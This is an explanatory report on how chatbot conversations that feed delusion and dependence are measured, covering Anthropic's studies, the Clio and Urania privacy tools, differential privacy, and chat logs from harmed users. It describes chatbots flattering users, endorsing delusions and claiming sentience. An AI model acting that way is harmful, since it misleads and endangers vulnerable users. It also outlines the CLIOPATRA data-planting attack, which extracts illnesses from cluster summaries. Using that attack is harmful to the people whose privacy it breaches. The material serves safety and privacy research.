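Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. The ratings seem good enough to show which topics carry the most risk and what tends to go wrong, since errors would have to differ greatly between topics to create a gap as large as the one between relationships and software. The estimated rate of severe cases is far less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

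### The rise during 2025

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited time but keeps a conversation longer if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on it. Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 of these conversations with feedback, from October 2024 to November 2025. They rated every month's conversations with the same classifiers. Adler criticised OpenAI for leaving out this kind of comparison.

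The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% in August, then fell somewhat. That August figure is about twenty times the rate in ordinary conversations in December, so these percentages don't apply to Claude's users in general.

The rates rose most sharply soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the new models may have been partly responsible. But the rates kept rising for several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared almost at once. Conversations also shifted toward personal topics, but that can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those topics too.

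Vulnerability rose more than any other amplifying factor, which could mean that more people in difficulty were using Claude, or that people had become more willing to tell it about their troubles.

The remaining explanation is that users were rating different conversations. As models improve, fewer people give a thumbs down for code that doesn't work, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those rated. In the researchers' monthly figures, thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. If that happened only because there were fewer complaints, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 9%, and the same number of troubling conversations would have made up a share about a tenth larger, for example 5.5% instead of 5%. That seems too small to explain a sharp rise, but other changes in who gave ratings could have added to it.

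### Why users approve

Across the whole sample, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds. Thumbs-up ratings can therefore favor these conversations, a problem OpenAI had already run into when it trained GPT-4o partly on such ratings.

Anthropic also reports that approval fell below average once users appeared to have acted on Claude's output. This is weak evidence that people eventually notice the harm, because the definition makes the result almost inevitable. The classifier counts an action as distorted only if the user took it because of Claude and either expressed regret or resentment about it or said it did not reflect their own judgement. Someone who damaged a friendship by sending an angry message that Claude wrote, but remained satisfied, would not count.

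A conversation can show signs of actual reality distortion without the user expressing regret, and approval of these conversations stayed above average. This is the more worrying finding for detecting delusion, because the people who most need help may be the least likely to complain.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering replies. Companies often train a chatbot with a preference model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model to select the best. This selection barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model was therefore safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies.

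Anthropic has since tried to reduce the problem at its source. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic replies in 9% of conversations in which people sought advice about their lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. It was also twice as high when users pushed back against Claude (18% versus 9%), which someone defending a delusion is likely to do.

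Anthropic trained its next models on invented conversations about relationships, because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it improved on other topics too. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so, like OpenAI's hard tests, it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use. Training on the topic with the most cases is a good way to lower the average, but it is less clear how much it helps the smaller number of people who ask Claude to confirm that they are prophets.

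### From conversations to users

The study's main limitation is that privacy rules confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. If someone asked Claude sixty questions about what to eat and wear in a single chat, it would probably be rated severe for reliance, but if they asked the same questions in sixty separate chats, each might be rated none.

Harm can also span several conversations. A user might have Claude write a message to an ex-partner on Monday, then open a new chat on Tuesday to say that it went badly. Monday's transcript contains no regret, and Tuesday's may not mention that Claude wrote the message. Clio's summaries describe some users who linked their own conversations, keeping "memory files", anniversary dates and shared journals so that a Claude persona they loved would carry over from one chat to the next.

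Without linkage, the same rate of severe conversations is compatible with very different numbers of affected users. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, and 0.076% of all conversations have severe reality distortion potential. If these conversations fall on users purely at random, the share of users who have at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵²⁰ = 33%

At the other extreme, 0.15% of users might have such conversations half the time and everyone else never, which again gives a rate of about 0.076%. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which people are affected for eight weeks, as the Danish student was.

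| How the severe conversations are spread | Users affected in a week | Users affected in a year | Severe conversations per affected user in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random across all users | 0.76% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Half the conversations of some users, for eight weeks each | 0.15% | about 1% | 40 |
| Half the conversations of the same users, all year | 0.15% | 0.15% | 260 |

If a third of users each have about one bad conversation a year, there is no small group to find, and a company should concentrate on changing how Claude replies to everyone. If 0.15% of users have 260 each, changing the replies would still help, but those users may also need individual help. In the eight-week case, the company would also have to find those users quickly.

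The truth is probably between the extremes. Many of Clio's summaries describe people who keep coming back for confirmation, which suggests that the severe conversations are concentrated in relatively few users, but the summaries can't show how few. The table also shows why Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users. Depending on how the severe conversations are spread across users, Anthropic's figure could correspond to twice OpenAI's weekly rate or ten times it, and the two companies were also looking for different things.

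Anthropic could test whether severe conversations cluster in the same users by taking 100 users who had one and checking the rating of one other conversation that each of them had in the same week. If severe conversations fall at random, probably none of those 100 other conversations would be severe, but if affected users have them half the time, about 50 would be. The test would use only the ratings, so nobody would need to read the conversations.

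This would require linking ratings to users, as OpenAI did in its study with MIT. Anthropic can already match conversations to users for some purposes. For its study of personal guidance, it filtered a sample of a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. A search for drift would need to keep the repeated users that this filter removed.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it has proposed studying disempowerment user by user. Its most recent research, *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), does study individual users. It covers about 2,000 Claude users and finds that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. That supports the decision not to treat heavy use as a sign of dependence. But if 0.15% of users had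 severe conversations half the time, a random sample of 2,000 would include only about three of them.

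## Clio and Urania: learning from private chats without exposing them

Anthropic used a program called Clio, which groups similar chats and summarises each group, to describe the severe conversations in its study of 1.5 million without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. Anthropic renamed the program Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio protects privacy partly by discarding small groups, which makes it less suited to finding a small group of users. Google's alternative, Urania, adds random noise and has a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The same mathematics can protect a count of users in trouble with very little loss of accuracy, but it prevents anyone from using that count to find them.

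### How Clio works

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

1. Claude answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Anthropic calls the answers facets. Claude keeps each one to two sentences at most and has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters of similar ones.
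3. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from just outside it for contrast, and writes a name and a two-sentence description.
5. Claude rates how private each description is, from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the ones that give away private details.

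Analysts see the surviving descriptions and the size of each cluster. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out the third and fifth steps, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter description for the public, gives the example of a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts formed a cluster because they were all doing the same thing. A person who becomes deluded alone, over several weeks, leaves no such pattern across accounts.

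Clio may be more useful for finding a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic used it to discover that its safety classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their monsters' combat statistics. If a delusion classifier wrongly flagged a few thousand novelists, their conversations would easily form a cluster, and Anthropic could correct the classifier without reading their novels.

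### The original tests

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about 18 harmful topics such as dangerous home medical procedures, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers think the score was lower partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples.

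In a test of Clio's privacy protections, a model looked for private information at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of Claude's short answers about them, and none of the cluster descriptions.

Both results are encouraging for common topics. But each topic in the accuracy test made up about 5% of the conversations, so the 94% isn't evidence that Clio can find something 60 times rarer. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. The privacy test probably covered few clusters. If they averaged 100 conversations each, there were only about 50 clusters, and finding no private details in 50 descriptions is compatible with as many as 6% of descriptions containing them.

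### Three outside studies

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's users: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received descriptions and totals but never saw the chats themselves. They could publish results unfavorable to Anthropic, which could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy.

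The Stanford researchers found that in more than half of conversations, users gave Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Neither subject has much to do with dependence or delusion. The Oxford study is more relevant because it looked at how people feel while they use Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These are patterns within conversations, so they don't show whether Claude's warmth made users more positive or positive users made Claude warmer.

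Mistakes were hard to notice because nobody could read the chats. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company withheld every answer to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

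The appendix also gives advice for any search for rare harm. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name trivial ones. Cluster descriptions tend toward the worst interpretation of the chats, and two runs on the same chats produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to learn what each category contains.

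None of the three studies could have detected drift, because each used a random sample of conversations. Suppose a user has 40 delusional conversations over eight weeks and a study samples one conversation in every 1,000. The sample has a 4% chance of including any of the 40, and less than a 0.1% chance of including two. A study of drift would have to sample users and then take all of each user's conversations. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time.

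### The CLIOPATRA dispute

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio leaks private details by accident. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could make it leak them. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker was an outsider who could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom.

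The attack correctly identified the target's illness in up to 65% of the artificial chats, and it was almost always right when it gave an answer. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The 65% figure came from a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of open models. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, the figure was 17%.

Those tests used only about 1,000 chats, far fewer than Anthropic normally analyses. In a further test with Claude models, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The 2% figure is very imprecise because it represents two chats out of 100. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain disclosures are a serious breach, which seems right for a system that handles medical conversations.

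Clio's final privacy check passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had recovered an illness, and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Tamkin and colleagues had measured the checking model's accuracy at 98%, but they tested it on examples with inserted details such as names and addresses. In the attack, the model treated a person's age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

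When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible, and described defences it was exploring. In the appendix, it argues that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when Anthropic would take its sample or what the researchers would ask. Those conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous number of chats and get past automated and human review. Anthropic calls this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

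Anthropic also commissioned an audit from privacy specialists at Imperial College London. In two weeks with the cluster descriptions from the three outside studies, they could not identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, might have both a motive to plant conversations and advance knowledge of a study's design. Anthropic considered planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but not together. The auditors also worked only from finished results, so they could not test what happens when someone interferes with the data beforehand.

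The two findings are compatible. The audit is decent evidence that the published descriptions expose nobody, and CLIOPATRA is good evidence that Clio's protections can fail against a determined attacker. Peter Kairouz, one of CLIOPATRA's three authors, also helped build Urania, so he has some stake in how Clio and Urania compare, but the weakness found in Clio doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Why rare patterns disappear

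Anthropic rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations it studied as severe for reality distortion potential. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would include about 190 such conversations. Some users believe they are being watched, others that they are prophets, and others that a stranger loves them, so the conversations would differ. If they split evenly into five variants, each would have 38 conversations. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum cluster size, but a minimum of 50 would exclude all five variants, even though their combined total is nearly four times that.

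The 38 conversations about being a prophet might not form their own cluster. Clio usually groups conversations by topic, so k-means could place them with ordinary questions about religion. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release. In either case, the conversations would still be in the data, but under a description that didn't indicate they were there.

A minimum cluster size can remove many kinds of conversation while barely reducing the total number of conversations. In a test on 3,000 artificial conversations, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) found that a minimum of 25 cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 lost clusters contained about 7% of the private details that Mehta had planted at random, so they probably contained about 7% of the conversations.

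A larger sample would help. With five equal variants and a minimum of 50, each variant would reach the minimum on average in a sample of about 330,000 conversations. A variant that made up a twentieth of the severe conversations would need a sample of 1.3 million, or 13 million if Anthropic raised the minimum to 500. Larger samples also made the CLIOPATRA attack less successful, so increasing the sample size can help both protect privacy and find rare harm. But no sample is large enough to reveal a person whose delusion resembles nobody else's.

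### Differential privacy

Leaving out small groups doesn't always hide them. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. Readers can still work out that the one remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if Anthropic omits that category.

Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

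Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Adding or removing one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much change is allowed, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails, and it can be zero.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose an employer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a particular worker is among the people counted as delusional. After seeing the published count, the employer could reasonably raise that estimate to at most about one in 370, even if they already know everything about everyone else in the data.

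One person changes a simple count by at most one. The company adds noise *z* to the count from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of each value is proportional to e^(−ε|*z*|). If the true count changes by one, the probability of any published number changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the noise is usually one or two people and exceeds three only about 5% of the time.

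A count of 190 might therefore come out as 189 or 192. It can still be reported because someone decided in advance what to count, so the five variants are counted together and no minimum size is needed.

### What Urania gains and loses

Like Clio, Urania first summarises each conversation and converts the summary to numbers. Its clustering algorithm is differentially private, so no single conversation has much influence on where the clusters form. Urania then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Finally, a language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

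The last model never receives a conversation, so it has no private details to reveal. Further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Clio's protection depends on Claude following instructions to leave out private details, but Urania's guarantee would hold even if its language models failed to follow their instructions.

Urania's privacy protection makes its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The table gives the total ε that each setting used for the keyword list, clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts.

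| Setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

As privacy increased, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but they suspect that the method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. Rare conversations seem most likely to be excluded.

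The privacy guarantees are also weaker than the labels suggest. At ε = 5, the "high privacy" setting, one conversation can multiply the probability of a result by up to 148. At ε = 17 the factor is 24 million, which guarantees almost nothing. Actual protection may be much better than this worst case. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50 the range was 58% to 100%.

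Urania's descriptions are often vaguer. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list. A group of users who thought their phones were spying on them could also end up under mobile technology. A language model chose Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely to notice the lost detail.

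Google has since used Urania with a much stronger privacy guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted a person removed from a picture, and reported the answers only as percentages for each cluster. Total ε was at most 0.04. But they studied popular uses, and their average cluster held about 2,500 conversations. A pattern found in 0.076% of conversations would account for only about 1,600 in their whole sample, fewer than in one average cluster.

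### One conversation or a whole user

Urania's privacy guarantee covers a single conversation, which is a serious gap in a search for drift. For a user who contributes *k* conversations, the guarantee weakens from ε to *k* × ε. Someone who had one conversation a day for eight weeks would contribute 56, so if ε were 1 for each conversation, it would be 56 for the whole history, which is a worthless guarantee. The heaviest users, whom such a search is most concerned with, would have the least protection.

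Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, solves this problem by limiting how much each user can contribute. The method, DP-SPIN, starts with a fixed list of concepts and gives each record a score on a few of them. It adds up each user's scores and, if the total exceeds a limit *B*, shrinks them in proportion:

user's contribution = *B* × (user's scores) ÷ max(*B*, user's total)

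With *B* = 1, a user whose scores add up to 40 counts for no more than a user whose scores add up to 1. DP-SPIN then totals all users' contributions and adds noise. The guarantee covers everything a user wrote. The concepts stay the same from one analysis to the next, so a company could compare March with April, which is hard when each run produces new clusters.

Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chats. Adding up a user's scores also loses their order, so someone who had ten delusional conversations in January and none since would look the same as someone who had just had ten in a row. To count drift, a company would have to work out each user's trajectory before adding anything up:

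1. Define drift in advance. For example, a user might count as drifting if under 5% of their conversations in the first four weeks contained delusional content and over 30% did in the next four.
2. Run a classifier automatically on all the conversations of a large random sample of users, and keep only its labels, in order, for each user.
3. Give each user a 1 if their labels meet the definition and a 0 if they don't.
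4. Add up the ones, add noise, and show staff only the noisy total.

OpenAI did something similar to the first three steps in its study with MIT, where it fitted a line to each heavy user's daily labels. The fourth step would barely reduce accuracy. In a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 24 users in crisis to 48, chance alone would typically move the smaller number by about five, so adding noise of one or two would make little difference.

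Repeating the count weakens the privacy guarantee, because the ε of every release adds up for anyone who is in all of them. A company that wanted to keep the total for a year at ε = 1 would have to divide it among the releases. The table shows the resulting average error as a share of the true number of drifting users.

| Drifting users | One release a year | Monthly releases | Weekly releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
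| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 12% | 52% |
| 20 | 5% | 60% | 260% |

A large service could publish a useful number every week, but not break it down by country, age and model, because many of the groups would have only a few drifting users.

Classifier errors would usually be a much bigger problem than the noise. Misjudging the classifier's specificity by a tenth of a percentage point can double an estimate, and noise of one or two people is trivial by comparison. Differential privacy can't correct these errors, so someone would still have to check the classifier's labels against real conversations, preferably ones that people had agreed to share.

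A fixed definition also covers only the behavior that people anticipated when they wrote it. In 2024, few people would have thought to count users who believed a chatbot had helped them make a historic discovery in mathematics. Clustering is better for noticing a new behavior, as long as enough users show it, and a noisy count is better for tracking that behavior afterwards.

### Why a private count cannot identify anyone

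Suppose a company tried to use the noisy total to decide whether one particular user was drifting. Differential privacy (with δ = 0) limits how well any such rule could work:

recall ≤ e^ε × (1 − specificity)

At ε = 1, a rule with 99% specificity could have a recall of at most 2.7%. Flagging 1% of people at random would achieve 1%. If one user in 1,000 were drifting, at most 0.27% of the people flagged would be true cases. A better classifier behind the total or a better algorithm can't get around these limits, because they follow from the definition of differential privacy. A result that reliably picked out one user would have to change a great deal when that user's data changed, which the definition forbids.

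The limit applies only to what leaves the system. In the second and third steps, the company's computers hold a list of users with a 1 or a 0 beside each, and anyone with access to it could look up a name. Liu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover the risks of collecting conversations in one place, and Razeghi's method requires trusting whoever holds the data. A hacker, a court order or a change of policy could expose the list. The company could reduce the risk by deleting each user's labels once it had the total, but it would need to keep them for at least the eight weeks the definition covers.

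To help a particular person, a company has to deliberately use that list or something like it. Anthropic's safety staff can already trace clusters to accounts, and OpenAI stores safety notes about some identified users. An automatic message that only the user sees would expose less, since no employee would need to know who received it, but it would also reach everyone the classifier had flagged by mistake.

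## Chat logs from people who were harmed

Testing a classifier for drift requires real conversations from people who drifted, and permission to read them. Moore and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, obtained chat logs from 19 such people, totaling 391,562 messages. The logs show how delusions develop over months of conversation, but they are much less useful for distinguishing those conversations from ordinary ones, because the team collected no logs from people who were not harmed.

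### Nineteen people

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey about harm from chatbots and invited people to upload their logs. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories, and Allan Brooks also helped find participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion.

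About half of the 19 logs contain pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contain discussions of whether the chatbot is sentient. One person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages, and the longest contains nearly a third of all the messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

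The researchers read samples of the logs, wrote 28 codes for what they found, and had a language model apply the codes to every message. Each code covers either the user's messages or the chatbot's. The table shows some of the results. The percentages are averages of each person's own rate, so each person counts equally, however long their log is.

| Code | Whose messages | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
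| Praises or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% |
| Has metaphysical themes, such as awakening or souls | Chatbot | 41.7% |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% |
| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | User | 18.7% |
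| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% |
| Expresses isolation | User | 1.6% |

The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, so a company looking for delusion should probably examine its chatbot's messages as well as the user's.

Moore and colleagues found some sign of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, though they also give the figure as more than 70% in one place. Both figures are less alarming than they sound because the sycophancy codes include encouragement and restating what the user said, which a chatbot also does when helping someone with a cover letter.

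### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had picked out and ten at random. Three people judged each message. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Given how often each of them said yes, they would have agreed on about 48.9% by chance, so

kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) = 0.57

or 0.566 before rounding. Agreement among the three people was 0.613, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The model therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. The comparison flatters it slightly, because a majority of three cancels out some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than one person.

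The random messages give a better idea of how the model performs on a whole log. The model applied the code in question to 49 of these 280 messages, and the human majority applied it to 25. Both applied it to only 19 of the same messages, a precision of 39% for the model. If the model overapplied codes to the same degree in the rest of the logs, the published rates are on average about twice what human readers would have found.

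Some codes are much more reliable than others. In the check, people confirmed 13 of the 14 messages the model had marked as claims of sentience, eight of the 12 it had marked as delusional thinking by users, and only four of the 13 it had marked as grand significance. For the most serious codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent.

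### What comes before a long conversation

Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages came before long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over) + error

The value of e^β₁ estimates the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message with the code to the number remaining after one without it, at the same relative point in a conversation. This ratio was more than two for romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. Conversations also continued for more messages after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it lacked or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

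The equation would give much the same result whether flirting keeps people talking or long conversations lead to flirting. Suppose a 1,000-message conversation turns romantic only in its last 100 messages, and a 100-message conversation never does. When each is 95% over, the romantic one has 50 messages left and the other has five. Romance therefore appears to be followed by ten times as many messages, even though it began only after the conversation had already reached 900.

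A third factor, such as loneliness, could also explain the link by leading someone to both flirt more and write more. The equation doesn't compare each person's romantic conversations with their other ones. Moore and colleagues call their results correlations and accept that either behavior could influence the other.

The order of individual messages is somewhat better evidence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. In their model, each delusional message has an influence that fades over the following turns. They estimated four kinds of influence:

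| Influence | Immediate strength | Turns until it halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

The strengths are in log-odds. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages had the largest total effect over a whole conversation. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse.

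A cause has to come before its effect, so this result supports the idea that the chatbots made users' delusions worse, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides may write delusional messages for a while, and the earlier ones will predict the later ones even if neither side is persuading the other. The labelling may also have strengthened the pattern, because the model that labelled each message also read the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional.

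Mehta and colleagues consider an experiment unethical. It would be unethical to make a chatbot encourage delusions, but a company could randomly give some users a version that less often claims to be sentient and see whether their conversations change.

### Replaying the conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs to test other models. It uses 589 extracts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. At each of the user's messages, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point, with the original chatbot's replies instead of its own earlier ones, and writes a reply. A language model then checks the reply for one of 16 behaviours.

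Every model therefore gets the same conversation, which makes the comparison fair. But the method can't show where the conversation would have gone with a different model. If a new model challenges a delusion in its first reply, the user's later messages still read as though the chatbot had agreed.

The table shows results for three of the behaviours, each tested on extracts that the researchers had picked for it.

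| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chatbot's replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers tested it again. As with OpenAI's hard tests, the researchers had picked bad replies, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The original chatbot may also have had instructions and memories that the test left out. Newer models should therefore be compared with GPT-4o's second attempt rather than the original replies, and GPT-5.4 still did far better than GPT-4o did on that attempt.

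Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions in only 9% of its replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%, the lowest rate of any model tested.

Longer conversations made some results worse. When the researchers put another 350 messages from the same conversation before each extract, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The main test used 20-message extracts, while the longest conversation in the logs has 5,067 messages, so the test probably overstates how safe models are in very long conversations.

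A company could also test a classifier on these extracts, but they are of little use for testing early detection because Moore and colleagues mostly chose them from the parts of the logs where each behaviour was most concentrated.

### Dependence on companion apps

The Stanford codes mainly cover delusion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines dependence in 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika, two apps on which people talk to chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. The 110 adults who donated the conversations had taken part in an earlier survey of the apps' users, so they weren't selected for having been harmed.

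Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate too much emotional reliance, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. They recorded harm separately, because people can rely on a chatbot for comfort without coming to harm.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. Five conversations accounted for 61% of those messages. The researchers found signs of harm connected to the chatbot in just 12 conversations (10.5%), most often negative emotions or dependency. At least 60 of the 72 conversations with a warning behaviour therefore showed no harm. If a company flagged everyone who showed one of the behaviours, at least five in six flags would be wrong, judging by what people wrote. (Some may have come to harm without mentioning it.)

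The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. This is a weak warning sign, because the apps are meant for companionship.

Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. For each behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues reported the best of many combinations of model and prompt. They required an F1 score of at least 0.70, along with good overall performance on messages with and without the behaviour. F1 combines precision and recall:

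F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't apply to ordinary conversations. One message in five in their test sets contained the behaviour, far more than in ordinary use. Emotional dependence on the chatbot, for example, appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages, and the best F1 for it was 0.784. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall in the test would have an F1 of 0.80 and a specificity of 95%. At a prevalence of 1.4%, its precision would be only 19%.

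The two behaviours that no model detected were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people and users returning to the chatbot compulsively. These are among the closest of the 14 to dependence as this report defines it. They were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second, so the failure may reflect the shortage of examples more than the models' ability. Compulsive return is also hard to see within one conversation. A company could detect it more easily by linking a user's conversations and looking at when they took place.

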